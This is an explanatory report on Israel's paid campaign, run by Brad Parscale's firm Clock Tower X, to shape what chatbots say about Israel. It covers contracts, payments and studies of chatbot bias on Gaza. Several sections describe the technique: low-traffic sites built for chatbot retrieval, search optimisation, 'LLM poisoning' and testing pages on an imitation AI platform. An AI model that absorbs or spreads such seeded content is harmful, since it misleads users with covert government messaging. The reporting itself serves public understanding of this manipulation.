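# Israel's campaign, run by Brad Parscale, to influence what AI chatbots say about Israel

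## What is the Parscale campaign, and how did it become known?

Since September 2025, the government of Israel has paid Clock Tower X, a firm in Medina, Ohio, to run a publicity campaign in the United States. The firm belongs to Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 re-election campaign, and the money reaches it through the German subsidiary of Havas, a French advertising group. In a filing with the US Justice Department, Clock Tower X (2026) described the work as a nationwide campaign "to combat anti-Semitism". Much of it uses methods common in recent American elections, such as short videos, online advertising and mass text messages. Parscale's team also built a set of websites, including paxpoint.org, factsignal.org and allyvia.org, mainly for chatbots. Hardly anyone visits these sites, but the team hopes that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar programs will draw on them when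 Americans ask about Israel, Gaza or Iran.

Parscale confirmed this aim to the Washington Examiner in March 2026 and said that getting accurate information into search and AI systems was "ethical and critical" (*Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT...*).

The effect is much less certain. The Examiner's reporters could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite any of the sites. In July 2026, the news site Drop Site asked Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States. Perplexity answered yes, and its top source was allyvia.org, according to YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract...* (2026). Disinformation experts who reviewed Drop Site's material concluded that the campaign is working, according to a Drop Site article that the Quincy Institute carries as *Israel Is Paying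 Millions to Train AI Chatbots How to Talk About Gaza* (2026). It is less clear how often chatbots draw on the sites in ordinary use, and Parscale's team has declined to publish its own data.

### Chatbots, models and the two ways in

A chatbot is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot or Perplexity, that answers questions in ordinary language. It runs on a language model, which its makers have trained on large amounts of text to predict and write text. The text the model learns from before release is its training data. Many chatbots also use retrieval, which means they search the web during a conversation and add the pages they find to the text they answer from.

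A government that wants more favorable chatbot answers can therefore try to get its pages into the training data or get them retrieved. Reporting on Clock Tower X has often conflated the two, partly because the contract's wording is vague. The firm promised in the contract "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". (GPT, for "generative pre-trained transformer", is the kind of language model ChatGPT is named after.) When the contract became public, Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* took the phrase to mean new data for models to train on. Drop Site later used the term "LLM poisoning" (LLM stands for large language model).

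The people doing the work describe it more modestly. Scott Stouffer is the founder of Market Brew, a search-modelling company that worked on the sites and in which Parscale's firm invests. He told Axios, for its later article *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign*, that nobody can persuade an AI system directly, and that the most one can do is make information easier for it to retrieve. Stouffer has an obvious interest in the milder description, but the distinction he draws is real. A chatbot's link to allyvia.org is evidence that it retrieved the site, but little evidence of what its model learned in training.

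### Parscale before the contract

Parscale was a little-known web designer in San Antonio when he got his first work for Trump, building a web presence for the family business. Burke and Suderman (2024) traced his later career for the Associated Press in *Former Trump campaign manager who used Cambridge Analytica to target Facebook ads*. He was among the first hires of Trump's 2016 campaign and ran its digital side, which used a large database of social media accounts to target voters with Facebook ads. The campaign also worked with Cambridge Analytica, a British data firm that dissolved after the election while facing investigations over a breach of 87 million Facebook accounts. "I pretty much used Facebook to get Trump elected in 2016," Parscale said on a podcast six years later.

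Trump promoted Parscale to run the re-election campaign, then replaced him in 2020, not long after a rally in Tulsa drew an embarrassingly small crowd. Parscale briefly decided to leave politics. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, he wrote to a former colleague that he felt "guilty for helping" Trump win. But his new company, Campaign Nucleus, soon set up a website for Trump after the large technology companies restricted his access to their platforms. Between 2023 and the spring of 2024, Trump's campaign, the Republican National Committee and related committees paid Campaign Nucleus and other companies linked to Parscale more than $2.2 million.

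In January 2024, Parscale told a church audience in Pasadena that their movement needed its own language models, texting systems and influencers so that it wouldn't depend on the mainstream media and the big companies. At a political conference that April, he presented software that could use AI to make "stunning web pages in seconds", with content that looked like a media outlet's. Another slide read "Empower your team to create their own news". Amanda Elliott, a Republican digital strategist, told Burke and Suderman that a good part of what he was pitching had been around for years and that "we're just calling it AI". Websites, AI, texts and influencers have all since appeared in reporting on his work for Israel, though he denies having hired influencers for it.

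He had also been active in Israel well before he registered as its agent. By the spring of 2024 he was saying publicly that he had been "helping over there a lot with the war with Hamas". According to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Ynet's *$45 million for AI text messages* (2026), he flew to Israel late that year to put a proposal to the government. He told officials that companies he had built or invested in were "probably the biggest thing outside Fox News" in the fight against misinformation and hatred of Jews. Parscale dates the effort to 2023. In a statement for the Washington Examiner's *Brad Parscale pushes back on Vance's claim of Israeli influence campaign*, he said he had acted because he saw hatred of Jews rising, "not because of any government agenda".

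By the time Parscale signed with Havas, he had recently become chief strategy officer of Salem Media Group, a conservative Christian company whose radio and podcast hosts include Hugh Hewitt and Lara Trump, the president's daughter-in-law. The contract also provided for placing Israel's messages with Salem.

### Why Israel wanted help in 2025

Israel's war in Gaza, which began after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, was nearly two years old, and American support for Israel had fallen a long way. In a July 2025 Gallup poll cited by Responsible Statecraft, the Quincy Institute's online magazine, only 9% of Americans aged 18 to 34 backed the military action in Gaza. In late September, a poll by the New York Times and Siena College found that a majority of Americans opposed sending Israel more economic and military aid. The American firm Stagwell Global, polling for the Israeli Foreign Ministry,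 got results much friendlier to Israel than other pollsters did. Even so, 47% of the Americans it surveyed believed that Israel was committing genocide.

Israel had been losing support among Democrats for years, and the new worry was that it was losing young conservatives too. Shortly before his assassination in September 2025, the conservative activist Charlie Kirk wrote to the Israeli government that hostility to Israel and to Jews was spreading into the "conservative MAGA community" (MAGA is Trump's slogan, "Make America Great Again"). Kirk said he was writing out of love for Israel and thought the country was "losing the information war". Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu made a similar point that September, when he told a group of pro-Israel influencers that weapons change over time and that social media was now the most important one.

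Ynet's *Israel hired Trump's former digital guru to sway MAGA over Iran deal* (2026) reports that an Israeli Foreign Ministry official told Time magazine the campaign was also meant to stop young conservatives from drifting away from Israel. The official said Parscale had argued that he was uniquely placed to reach them. This aim explains the choice of Parscale better than the official purpose does. Parscale acknowledged to Time that keeping young conservatives on Israel's side was one of his goals. He also believed that chatbots were drawing mostly on anti-Israel material, and that Israel was therefore losing on chatbots as well as on TikTok.

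Clock Tower X also filled a gap left by SKDKnickerbocker, a public relations firm close to the Democrats that Havas had earlier hired on a $600,000 contract. The Forward described that job as promoting the story of the Bibas family, whose mother and two small sons died as hostages of Hamas. According to Responsible Statecraft, it involved a bot farm that spread pro-Israel narratives on social media. SKDKnickerbocker ended the work early and deregistered in late August 2025, two days after Clock Tower X drafted its own contract.

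### How the campaign came to light

The contract became public because US law required Parscale to file it. The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA) requires people who do political or publicity work for a foreign government, party, company or person to register with the Justice Department and disclose that work. The law calls them agents, but the term does not imply spying. Their contracts and copies of the material they distribute go into a public file that anyone can read online. For the period from 18 May to 2 August 2026 alone, the Justice Department lists fifty documents under Clock Tower X's number, 7649, most of them copies of campaign material.

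Parscale registered the firm on 18 September 2025. On the form he stated that the State of Israel supervised Havas's work, as Mediaite's *Former Trump Campaign Manager Registers as Foreign Agent for Israel* noted that month. Responsible Statecraft was the first to report the contract, and it identified Market Brew's software as one of the tools. Axios followed on 30 September, crediting the Quincy Institute. Both quoted the clause about GPT conversations. Within two weeks of the registration, it was public who was paying, that the initial price was $6 million and that chatbots were a target. On 6 October, Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches and ChatGPT* (2025) covered the deal alongside other contracts that Israel had placed through Havas.

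A filing of 26 December raised the contract to $9 million. Poulson's *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager* pointed out that the firm was publishing under many brand names. On 9 February 2026, Responsible Statecraft published *Mysterious 'peace' groups are sending Americans pro-Israel texts*, which opens with a mother in Alabama who had exchanged messages for three days with "John" from "Friends for Peace". The magazine traced the texts to Parscale's firm.

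Within days of the United States and Israel going to war with Iran at the end of February, the websites began publishing articles about the war. In March the Washington Examiner counted at least eleven of the sites and asked Parscale about its findings. "You didn't 'uncover' anything," he replied, saying that all of it was in his filings. He was right about the contract and the sites. Sludge's *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran for Israel* (2026), published on 3 April, looked more closely at the Iran articles, some of which presented the bombing as a liberation that Iranians welcomed.

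Axios returned to the story on 25 April, reporting that Israel "has launched" a campaign to reshape how AI platforms portray it, although the contract had been public for seven months and Axios had quoted its chatbot clause the previous September. The April article added details from inside the project: Parscale's reasons, Stouffer's account of the method, and the team's practice of testing its pages on an imitation AI platform it had built for the purpose. Axios also ran a ChatGPT query based on the wording of one of the campaign's sites, and ChatGPT cited none of the sites.

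From May the reporting turned to money and Washington politics. The Intercept's *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money*, published on 28 May, used a new filing to show how much Clock Tower X had passed on to other firms. In early June Clock Tower X filed a new, far larger agreement with Havas. In mid-July Time reported that some US officials suspected paid influencers of working against Trump's ceasefire deal with Iran, which Parscale denied. Days later, The Wall Street Journal valued the contract at more than $45 million and mentioned that chatbots had at times linked to Allyvia. Time's account of the influencers relies heavily on unnamed people, so it is less well supported than the reporting on contracts and websites, which anyone can check against the Justice Department's file.

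Drop Site's article of 28 July returned to the chatbots, with test queries and an analysis of training data. In August Politico identified a second Israeli project with a similar aim, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* reports that the advertising firm Piro runs the institute with Israeli money, and that the institute published more than 100 articles in under a month. Piro is a different contractor from Clock Tower X, but later coverage tends to treat the two projects as one. YAC News did so on 2 October 2026, in one of the longest accounts of the affair to appear before December. The small outlet disclosed that it had used Claude, one of the chatbots at issue, to research and draft the piece. Its article also reports that chatbots cited "the material" of both projects, without separating them, though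 a citation of the Hanover Institute is not evidence that Parscale's sites influence chatbots.

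## What did the contracts require, and where did the money go?

Clock Tower X's first contract with Havas ran until 31 December 2025 and mostly covered ordinary digital publicity. Each month the firm had to produce at least 100 "root creative assets" (original videos, graphics, audio or texts) and 5,000 variants of them, according to Sludge. At least 80% of the content had to suit Gen Z, people born roughly between 1997 and 2012, on platforms such as TikTok, Instagram and YouTube.

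The firm also promised 50 million paid impressions a month, at an average cost of less than $2 per thousand. An impression is one showing of an ad, so a single person can account for many. The Washington Examiner called the expectations ambitious, but at that price the target would cost less than $100,000 a month, which is less than a fifteenth of the $1.5 million that Havas agreed to pay. Either Clock Tower X expected to beat the target by a wide margin, or most of the money was for other things.

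The contract also covered the "integration of narrative messaging" into the properties of Salem Media, where Parscale is an executive. Salem has 82 radio stations and runs websites such as Townhall and RedState, according to The American Conservative's *FARA Filing Shows Plans to Promote Pro-Israel Messaging*. The article said the wording suggested something subtler than clearly marked sponsored content. Parscale and Salem told The Wall Street Journal that they do not pay hosts to say anything specific about Israel and that the money went to online advertising, according to Ynet. The payments disclosed so far fit that account, though the contract's wording allowed much more than buying ads.

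Clock Tower X also had to run monthly search optimisation campaigns, using Market Brew's software to "improve the visibility and ranking of relevant narratives", according to the contract as quoted in Truthout's *Israel Has a New $6M Plan to Flood Gen Z Platforms*. It had to give Israel a research report on American culture, demographics and sentiment within 30 days.

### The clause about chatbots

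The promised "GPT framing results on GPT conversations" were to come from websites and content, but the clause does not specify how these would affect chatbots' answers. The phrase is not standard in advertising or AI. In communication research, framing usually means choosing which aspects of a subject to stress. If the clause uses the word this way, Israel was paying for chatbots to discuss it in terms it prefers, for example as an ally that benefits Americans.

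Truthout and Axios both took the phrase to refer to training data. Retrieval seems the more likely route, partly because the contract also provided for search optimisation and partly because it lasted only about four months. A page published in October 2025 might have no effect through training until a new model came out, possibly long after the contract had ended, but retrieval could pick it up much sooner.

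Havas could check the number of videos and impressions against a target. The published accounts of the contract mention no such target for chatbots. They don't specify how many answers had to change, or list any chatbots or questions. The performance measure the Washington Examiner found in the contract was "sentiment movement" among the people the content reached. Clock Tower X could in principle achieve that with videos alone, without changing any chatbot answers.

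### When the contract began

Press reports date the contract differently because they refer to different steps. According to Truthout, Clock Tower X drafted it on 27 August 2025, which is probably why the Washington Examiner and Sludge say the firm was hired in August. YAC News dates the signing to 8 September, and Parscale registered the firm on 18 September.

Only YAC News reports the date of signing, but the date is plausible. According to a footnote on the Justice Department's form, agents must register within ten days of becoming agents, and 18 September is ten days after 8 September.

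### How the money reaches Ohio

The client is Israel's Foreign Ministry. Its chief of staff, Eran Shayovich, is the contact for the work, and his LinkedIn profile describes him as the leader of a publicity effort called "project 545", Truthout reported. The name may come from the ministry's budget. In 2025 the ministry received an extra 545 million shekels for public diplomacy, according to The Times of Israel's *Massive public diplomacy budget boost approved for Foreign Ministry*.

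The ministry works through the Israeli Government Advertising Agency, known by its Hebrew acronym LaPam. LaPam uses Havas, whose Frankfurt subsidiary pays Clock Tower X, which then pays subcontractors. The Justice Department's list of Clock Tower X's filings doesn't mention LaPam and gives the foreign principal as the "State of Israel via Havas Media Germany GmbH". The evidence for LaPam's role comes from Truthout's report and from filings by Havas's other American contractors. Targeted Communications Global, a firm close to the Republican Party, named LaPam as its foreign principal in a July filing with the U.S. Department of Justice (2026). Piro's filings with the U.S. Department of Justice also name LaPam.

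With a chain of contracts this long, the people at the far end may not know who is paying. The Daily Caller, a conservative news site, sold advertising space to Targeted Communications in October 2025. A spokesman later said the buyer appeared in the site's records as "LAPAM" and its sales representative did not know what that was, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Israel targets X users, right-wing media with $2 million ad push*. Responsible Statecraft counted seven American subcontractors of Havas that had registered to work for Israel within a year. Parscale's contract is the largest of those known. One of the seven, Show Faith by Works, expected more than $3.25 million over five months for a campaign aimed at Christians, according to The Forward's *Israel to spend up to $4.1 million on Christian PR campaign*.

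### Who received it

The best record of the spending so far is a disclosure from May 2026. By then, Clock Tower X had received over $15 million from Havas and passed on $13 million of it, The Intercept reported. The largest share went to SparkFire Technologies, which runs the campaign's AI text messages. The Intercept reported that share as $6 million, while the Journal reported $6.5 million by mid-May, a figure Ynet repeats.

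Just under $5 million went to Portman Road Strategies for media placement, consulting, polling and advertising. Mike Shields, a former chief of staff of the Republican National Committee, runs the firm. He and Parscale regularly recommended each other to Republican campaigns during Trump's first term. Shields also supplies most of Clock Tower X's team; 14 of its 18 members worked for Convergence Media, another company he leads.

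Salem Media Representatives, a Salem subsidiary, received over $500,000 for advertising. Close to $500,000 went to Three Tech, a software company founded in 2024 whose chief executive describes a team of "80 Serbian engineers". The Intercept also lists Eyesover, an AI company, as a recipient but gives no amount. The amounts it gives for other recipients total about $12 million. That leaves roughly $1 million for Eyesover and any unlisted recipients, and about $2 million that Clock Tower X had not passed on.

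Parscale had interests on both sides of some of these payments. His company Clock Tower X bought advertising from a subsidiary of Salem, which also employs him. Salem's vice president for communications has also registered as an agent of Israel to work on the contract. Parscale also owns Eyesover, whose software uses AI to gauge public opinion from social media and other online behaviour, according to 660 AM The Answer's *Brad Parscale appointed as Chief Strategy Officer of Salem Media Group*. It is unclear what Eyesover did for Israel's money. If it measured the "sentiment movement" on which Israel judges the campaign, one of Parscale's companies was evaluating another's work.

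Parscale's connection to Three Tech is looser. Three Tech is a "certified partner" of a marketing firm that shares Clock Tower X's address in Medina, but The Intercept does not show that Parscale owns any of Three Tech. A Three Tech employee also advertised jobs at Jackson Parker, a company whose Florida branch Parscale founded with the oil billionaire Tim Dunn. One of the jobs involved "strengthening public understanding of Israel" and complying with FARA, though The Intercept does not report any Israeli money going to Jackson Parker. Dunn also leads the foundation that is the largest institutional donor to WaterStone, a nonprofit that announced in May 2026 that it would buy the rest of Salem.

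None of this is necessarily improper. FARA does not stop agents from paying their own companies or their friends. The first contract named Salem and Market Brew, both tied to Parscale, so Havas agreed to their use from the start. It is less clear whether Havas or the ministry knew about Parscale's stake in each supplier, or compared their prices with those of other companies.

### How the total reaches $46.5 million

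The figures in the press range from $6 million to $46.5 million, mostly because they come from different stages of the work.

| Date | Sum | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $6 million | Four monthly payments of $1.5 million | First contract, reported by Sludge |
| December 2025 | $9 million in all | The first $6 million plus $3 million for advertising | Filing of 26 December, reported by Poulson and the Washington Examiner |
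| May 2026 | Over $15 million in all | Money received from Havas to date | Disclosure, reported by The Intercept |
| June 2026 | $31.5 million | Seven monthly payments of $4.5 million, April to October 2026 | Clock Tower X's filing of 7 June |
| July 2026 | $46.5 million in all | $15 million plus $31.5 million | Total given by Responsible Statecraft; the addition is an inference |

The June filing lists the seven payments but doesn't give a total. Responsible Statecraft reports a total of $46.5 million without showing the calculation. That figure equals the $15 million already received plus the $31.5 million in the new schedule.

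The calculation is reasonable but has two weak points. First, the published accounts do not explain the $6 million that arrived between the $9 million contract and the May disclosure. It may have paid for January to March 2026, which neither the first contract nor the June schedule covers. Second, the new schedule starts in April. If the $15 million already included April's payment, the calculation counts $4.5 million twice and the true total is about $42 million. The Wall Street Journal's figure of more than $45 million is evidence against an overlap, unless its reporters did the same addition.

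Sludge also reported that Clock Tower X would add matching funds of its own to the first $6 million. That would have been unusual for a contractor, and The Intercept's account of the May disclosure does not mention any matching funds.

The Jerusalem Post's *Israel spends millions to influence US opinion, WSJ reports* reported on 19 July that Parscale "was paid over $45 million", but that was the total Havas had agreed to pay. Only four of the seven payments covered months up to the end of July, so the total for work up to then was about $33 million. According to Ynet, Time gave a figure of $1.5 million a month in July. That was the rate in the first contract, and by July the monthly payment was three times as high.

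### How much went on chatbots

The filings do not show where the money went. The June schedule describes all seven payments as "Digital Advertising", but elsewhere on the form Clock Tower X calls the arrangement a "monthly fee for services". Havas was more specific with Targeted Communications, whose schedule, filed with the U.S. Department of Justice, separates about $6.2 million for consulting from $3.7 million for advertising.

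By May 2026, between $11 million and $12 million of the $15 million had gone to text messages, Portman Road Strategies and Salem. If none of that paid for the websites, roughly $3 million to $4 million at most was left for them and everything else, including Clock Tower X's own costs and profit. But some of it may have paid for the websites. Staff from Convergence Media helped set them up, according to the Washington Examiner, and Clock Tower X may have paid for their time through Shields's other firm. The Intercept reports no payment to Market Brew, whose software the contract named.

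Headlines that attribute the full $46.5 million to the chatbot work are misleading. Websites are cheap to build compared with buying ads or sending millions of texts, so the chatbot work may well have been a small part of the budget, even if it was important to the plan.

It is unclear whether the original chatbot clause still applied in 2026. The June filing lists no deliverables, and Clock Tower X described its planned work only as "Activities consistent with the registration". The websites kept publishing after the first contract's end date, which suggests that the work continued on similar terms.

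### Whether the work continues

The last payment in the schedule covers October 2026. As of early December, there was no public sign that Havas had renewed the contract or ended the work. The firm was still growing in the summer. The U.S. Department of Justice lists three new staff registrations on 31 July.

No new contract for Clock Tower X has appeared in the public file since October, but the firm could still have carried on through November, because the paperwork has tended to come late. Havas dated the current schedule 2 June, two months after the period it covers had begun. It dated the schedule for Targeted Communications 27 April 2026, almost four months after the last of the work listed, and that firm did not file it until July.

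### Israel's wider publicity budget

Ynet, citing the Journal, reports that other former Trump advisers who lobby for foreign governments such as Saudi Arabia, India and Qatar typically receive tens of thousands of dollars a month. Parscale's contract is far larger, but Clock Tower X passed most of its money on to suppliers, whereas the lobbyists are paid mainly for their own time.

Israel's budget for public diplomacy, or *hasbara* in Hebrew, is a better yardstick. The extra 545 million shekels (about $150 million) for 2025 was more than 20 times what such work had usually received, according to The Jerusalem Post. For 2026 the Israeli parliament approved about $730 million, nearly five times as much, according to The Times of Israel's *Israel just quintupled its PR budget to $730 million* (2026). That is 2.35 billion shekels, of which the government had already authorised 1 billion, according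 to The Jerusalem Post's *Smotrich, Sa'ar approve NIS 2.35 billion in hasbara budget*. The increase may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because the 2025 sum was added to the ministry's existing publicity spending and the 2026 sum may include such spending.

If the first $9 million was for 2025 and the remaining $37.5 million for 2026, Parscale's contract accounted for about 6% of Israel's publicity budget in the first year and 5% in the second. His monthly rate tripled, but Israel's publicity spending grew faster.

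## Were chatbots biased against Israel before the campaign?

Parscale justified the chatbot work by claiming that AI platforms were "predominantly drawing on anti-Israel information", in Axios's words, and that this was turning people against the country. His team has published no data to support the claim, but others have tested parts of it, and some of their results support him. Around the time Israel hired him, chatbots often cited Al Jazeera, the Qatari news network, when people asked about Gaza. Models that had to pick a side tended to pick the Palestinians. But none of the tests shows that most of the chatbots' sources were hostile to Israel, and a chatbot can cite a hostile source and still give a fair answer.

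### Which sources the chatbots cited

The most detailed evidence comes from *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) by Leah Siskind, a research fellow at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington policy institute known for its hard line on Iran. Between 1 October and 12 November 2025, her team asked ChatGPT 5.0, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 about 180 questions each. Clock Tower X had registered only weeks earlier, so the results are close to a pre-campaign baseline.

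The questions were split about evenly between Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan. Each topic had around 20 neutral questions and two reworded sets, one leaning towards each side. For example, one neutral question on Gaza was about what caused the war. The pro-Palestinian version was about how Israeli blockade and occupation had contributed, and the pro-Israel version was about how Hamas's attack had led to it. Every question ended with "Cite your sources", which few ordinary users would add and which may have produced more links than usual.

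Siskind reports that 57% of responses cited at least one "state-aligned" outlet, meaning one that follows a government's agenda and lacks editorial independence. At the launch event the next day, she gave the figure as 52%, according to FDD's transcript, *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026). In the written study, 52% is the figure for Al Jazeera alone.

Even that figure is hard to reproduce. Siskind counted 228 citations of Al Jazeera. If all three chatbots answered every question she lists, there were about 510 answers, so Al Jazeera could have been cited in at most 45% of them. She may have counted questions rather than answers, or left out answers without sources. Answers without sources became more common in October, when Claude began to attribute some answers to "general knowledge".

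When answering questions about Gaza, the chatbots cited Al Jazeera for 70% of the neutral questions and 65% of the pro-Israel ones. They cited Anadolu, Turkey's state news agency, for 37% of all Gaza questions. But when Siskind's team repeated the test through the API, the connection that software developers use, Al Jazeera's share on Gaza fell to 45%, and citations of Anadolu on the neutral questions fell from 14 to 2. Siskind could not explain the difference.

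The conservative Washington Free Beacon's *'Reliable' Al Jazeera Is Top Source for OpenAI and Google-Powered AI News* had offered similar evidence in September 2025, days after Parscale registered. It found that Al Jazeera was one of the two top sources for ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity on the conflict, and reported that the companies' AI products avoided openly pro-Israel outlets.

How bad this looks depends a lot on whether Al Jazeera counts as state-aligned. FDD's regional experts sorted the outlets by hand. They left out the BBC, which has public funding but makes its own editorial decisions. They included Al Jazeera because Qatar's government provides most of its money, members of the ruling family run it, and Qatar has little press freedom. If the 57% and the 52% are shares of the same set of responses, only 5% of responses cited a state-aligned outlet without also citing Al Jazeera.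 Someone who considers Al Jazeera a normal news organisation would see a much smaller problem, though Anadolu's share on Gaza would remain.

The classification also reflects who controls an outlet, not whether it is hostile to Israel. FDD's list includes Saudi Arabia's Al Arabiya and Singapore's Channel News Asia. It includes Chinese embassies but no Israeli outlets or ministries, so an answer that relied entirely on Israel's Foreign Ministry would have counted as free of state-aligned sources. Siskind did not rate the cited articles for hostility to Israel. Her percentages also count an answer that cited Al Jazeera among ten sources the same as one that cited only Al Jazeera, so her findings are not enough to support Parscale's word "predominantly."

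Wikipedia was the most cited source, appearing on 80% of the questions across the three topics. Siskind considers it biased too, and points to an investigation by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that fights antisemitism. The ADL found that at least 30 editors had worked together to skew articles on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Parscale's claim is easy to support if Wikipedia counts as hostile, but few people would describe it that way.

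The sample had fewer than 60 questions on Gaza, and small tests like this can overstate a problem. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, found much less Kremlin propaganda in chatbots' answers than earlier small studies had suggested.

### Why Al Jazeera comes up so often

Siskind's explanation is mostly about access. Many leading newspapers charge for their articles or block crawlers, the programs that AI companies use to fetch web pages. She cites a study by BuzzStream, a digital public relations firm, which found that 71% of major news sites block AI systems from retrieving their pages for answers as well as from using them as training data. Al Jazeera has more than a million free articles and does not block the main search crawlers.

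Ordinary search engines are less affected by articles they cannot read. At the FDD event, Siskind said that Google can still rank the New York Times highly because it only has to provide a link. A chatbot has to read the page before it can summarise it. In her example from the Gaza questions, ChatGPT was asked how Egypt and Qatar had supported Israeli efforts to secure a ceasefire, and it cited Al Mayadeen, a Lebanese outlet that the US State Department links to Hezbollah. The same question in Google produced no link to Al Mayadeen in the first 100 results.

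British evidence also suggests that access to publishers' work affects which sources chatbots use. *Revealed* (2026), by the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a London think tank, examined the sources that AI tools use for news. ChatGPT drew more on Al Jazeera than on the BBC, but most on the Guardian, Reuters and the Independent. IPPR says that AI companies pay some publishers, use others' work for free and leave out those that block them.

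Siskind also says Al Jazeera is very good at generative engine optimisation, which means writing and arranging pages so that chatbots are more likely to retrieve and cite them. That may be true, but a large free archive could produce much the same result without any special effort by Al Jazeera, and without anyone at an AI company wanting to make Israel look bad.

### What the models said about Israel

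Siskind found that chatbots' answers were often more balanced than the pages they linked to. In one case, ChatGPT said that more than 50% of Gaza was under some form of Israeli control, and linked to an Al Jazeera article whose headline said Israel had turned 70% of it into "no-go zones". She treats the two figures as conflicting, but they may be compatible, because an area can be off limits to civilians without being under military control.

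In March 2025, six months before Parscale's contract, the ADL published *Generating Hate*, a study that tested GPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta's Llama for bias. Researchers gave the models 86 statements about Jews, Israel, the war in Gaza and various conspiracy theories, and made them choose one of four answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". They queried each model 8,600 times and scored the answers from 1 to 4, with 4 as the least biased.

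All four models did worse on questions about Israel than on questions about Jews. GPT did worst on Israel and on the war with Hamas, and Claude refused to answer several questions on those two topics. ADL said in its press release, *Anti-Jewish and Anti-Israel Bias Found in Leading AI Models* (2025), that both models had shown "significant anti-Israel bias".

The scores themselves are less dramatic. When the researchers gave no name for the user, the average across all models and topics was 3.57, about halfway between "somewhat disagree" and "strongly disagree" with a biased statement. When they added a name such as Tova, Fatima or Eric, it fell to 3.4. The test's wording is also a problem, because the researchers asked for "the most likely answer" with minimal explanation, and a model could have taken that as a request to predict what most people would say. The ADL acknowledges that it used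 one scale for both false factual claims and prejudiced opinions, and calls the study exploratory.

Neither the ADL nor Builders for Tomorrow, which co-produced the study, is a neutral party. Builders for Tomorrow is a venture philanthropy group that wants to combat "anti-Jewish and anti-West ideologies". The funders of the ADL's technology centre include the Robert A. Belfer family, the Morningstar Foundation and the Quadrivium Foundation.

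A later ADL test of six models had rather different results. *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) evaluated more than 25,000 chats from August to October 2025, including open questions, longer conversations and requests to summarise documents. Claude scored 80 out of 100, and the ADL called it exceptional at countering anti-Zionist as well as anti-Jewish claims. ChatGPT scored 57, DeepSeek 50, Gemini 49, Llama 31 and xAI's Grok 21, according to JNS's *Early enough to stop artificial intelligence from having social media's Jew-hatred problem*.

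Claude went from one of the worst models on Israel in the first study to the best overall in the second, while Gemini went from least biased to fourth. Newer versions of the models may explain some of this, but the ADL also changed its scoring. In the first study it left refusals out of the averages, and in the second it gave higher scores to models that refused an antisemitic request and explained why. In both studies the models handled bias against Israel or Zionism worse than bias against Jews, which gives some support to Parscale's view.

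The clearest tilt appears in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study by Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues at Qatar University. They questioned nine models on 24 political issues and collected 3,117 responses. Three of the issues were which side is justified in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, whether Palestinians are oppressed, and whether they are entitled to their land. All nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini, Grok and China's DeepSeek, took the Palestinian side on all three.

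The university belongs to Qatar, which also funds Al Jazeera, so some caution is warranted. A bigger problem is that the questions pushed the models to take sides. "Are the Palestinians entitled to their land?" implies that the land is theirs. The reversed version asked whether Israelis are entitled to *their* land, and one can consistently answer yes to both. A person who asks a chatbot to explain the conflict may get a much more balanced answer.

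The models also seem to have answered without searching the web, and two of them ran on the researchers' own computers. If they did not search, the tilt came from their training, and adding pro-Israel pages to search results would not remove it.

Translating the questions into the main languages of the countries involved changed the models' positions more than any other method Alali and colleagues tried. The models tended to favor the side whose language the question was in. But no model changed its position on whether Palestinians are oppressed in any version of the test. Language may matter less for which sources chatbots cite. Joseph Bodnar of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies disinformation, said at the FDD event that it had made little difference to how often chatbots cited Russian state media.

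### Biased compared with what?

Parscale's team has not said what it counts as "anti-Israel information". If accurate reports of civilian deaths count, chatbots could provide such information without being biased. Researchers who measure bias use different standards.

*Digital Gatekeeping* (2025), an audit of search engines, classifies a text as pro-Palestinian if it favors the Palestinian narrative or elicits sympathy for that side, and as pro-Israel if it does the same for Israel, regardless of whether the text is true. The labelling guide in *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025) puts more weight on context. It treats the word "terrorist" as one-sided if the writer ignores Palestinian grievances, and a report of Israeli gunboats shelling the coast as one-sided if the writer ignores Israel's possible security concerns.

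*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) used a third standard, consistency. It described an invented violation of international law, swapped the aggressor and the victim, and checked whether the model judged the same acts the same way.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether Israel's conduct in Gaza is genocide. It replies that a United Nations commission of inquiry concluded in September 2025 that it is, that Israel rejects this and says it is defending itself against Hamas, and that legal scholars disagree. This answer is fair by the context standard because it includes both sides' positions. It probably leans against Israel by the sympathy standard because it opens with the most serious charge Israel's critics make. Applying the consistency standard requires comparing it with the chatbot's answer about another country. If the same chatbot, given the same facts about that country,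 says flatly that they amount to genocide, then its caution about Israel is a bias in Israel's favor.

Abboud and colleagues tested whether models are even-handed without first having to decide who is right about Gaza. They ran 5,600 pairs of prompts, some of them about genocide, on seven models that anyone can download. All seven were less even-handed about countries in conflict or political tension than about fictional countries or pairs such as France and Germany. The gap ranged from 0.5 to 2.1 points on a 15-point scale. These averages cover 16 pairs of countries, so they don't show whether the models lean for or against Israel. Since no two real wars are identical, the method also cannot show whether a particular answer about Gaza is correct.

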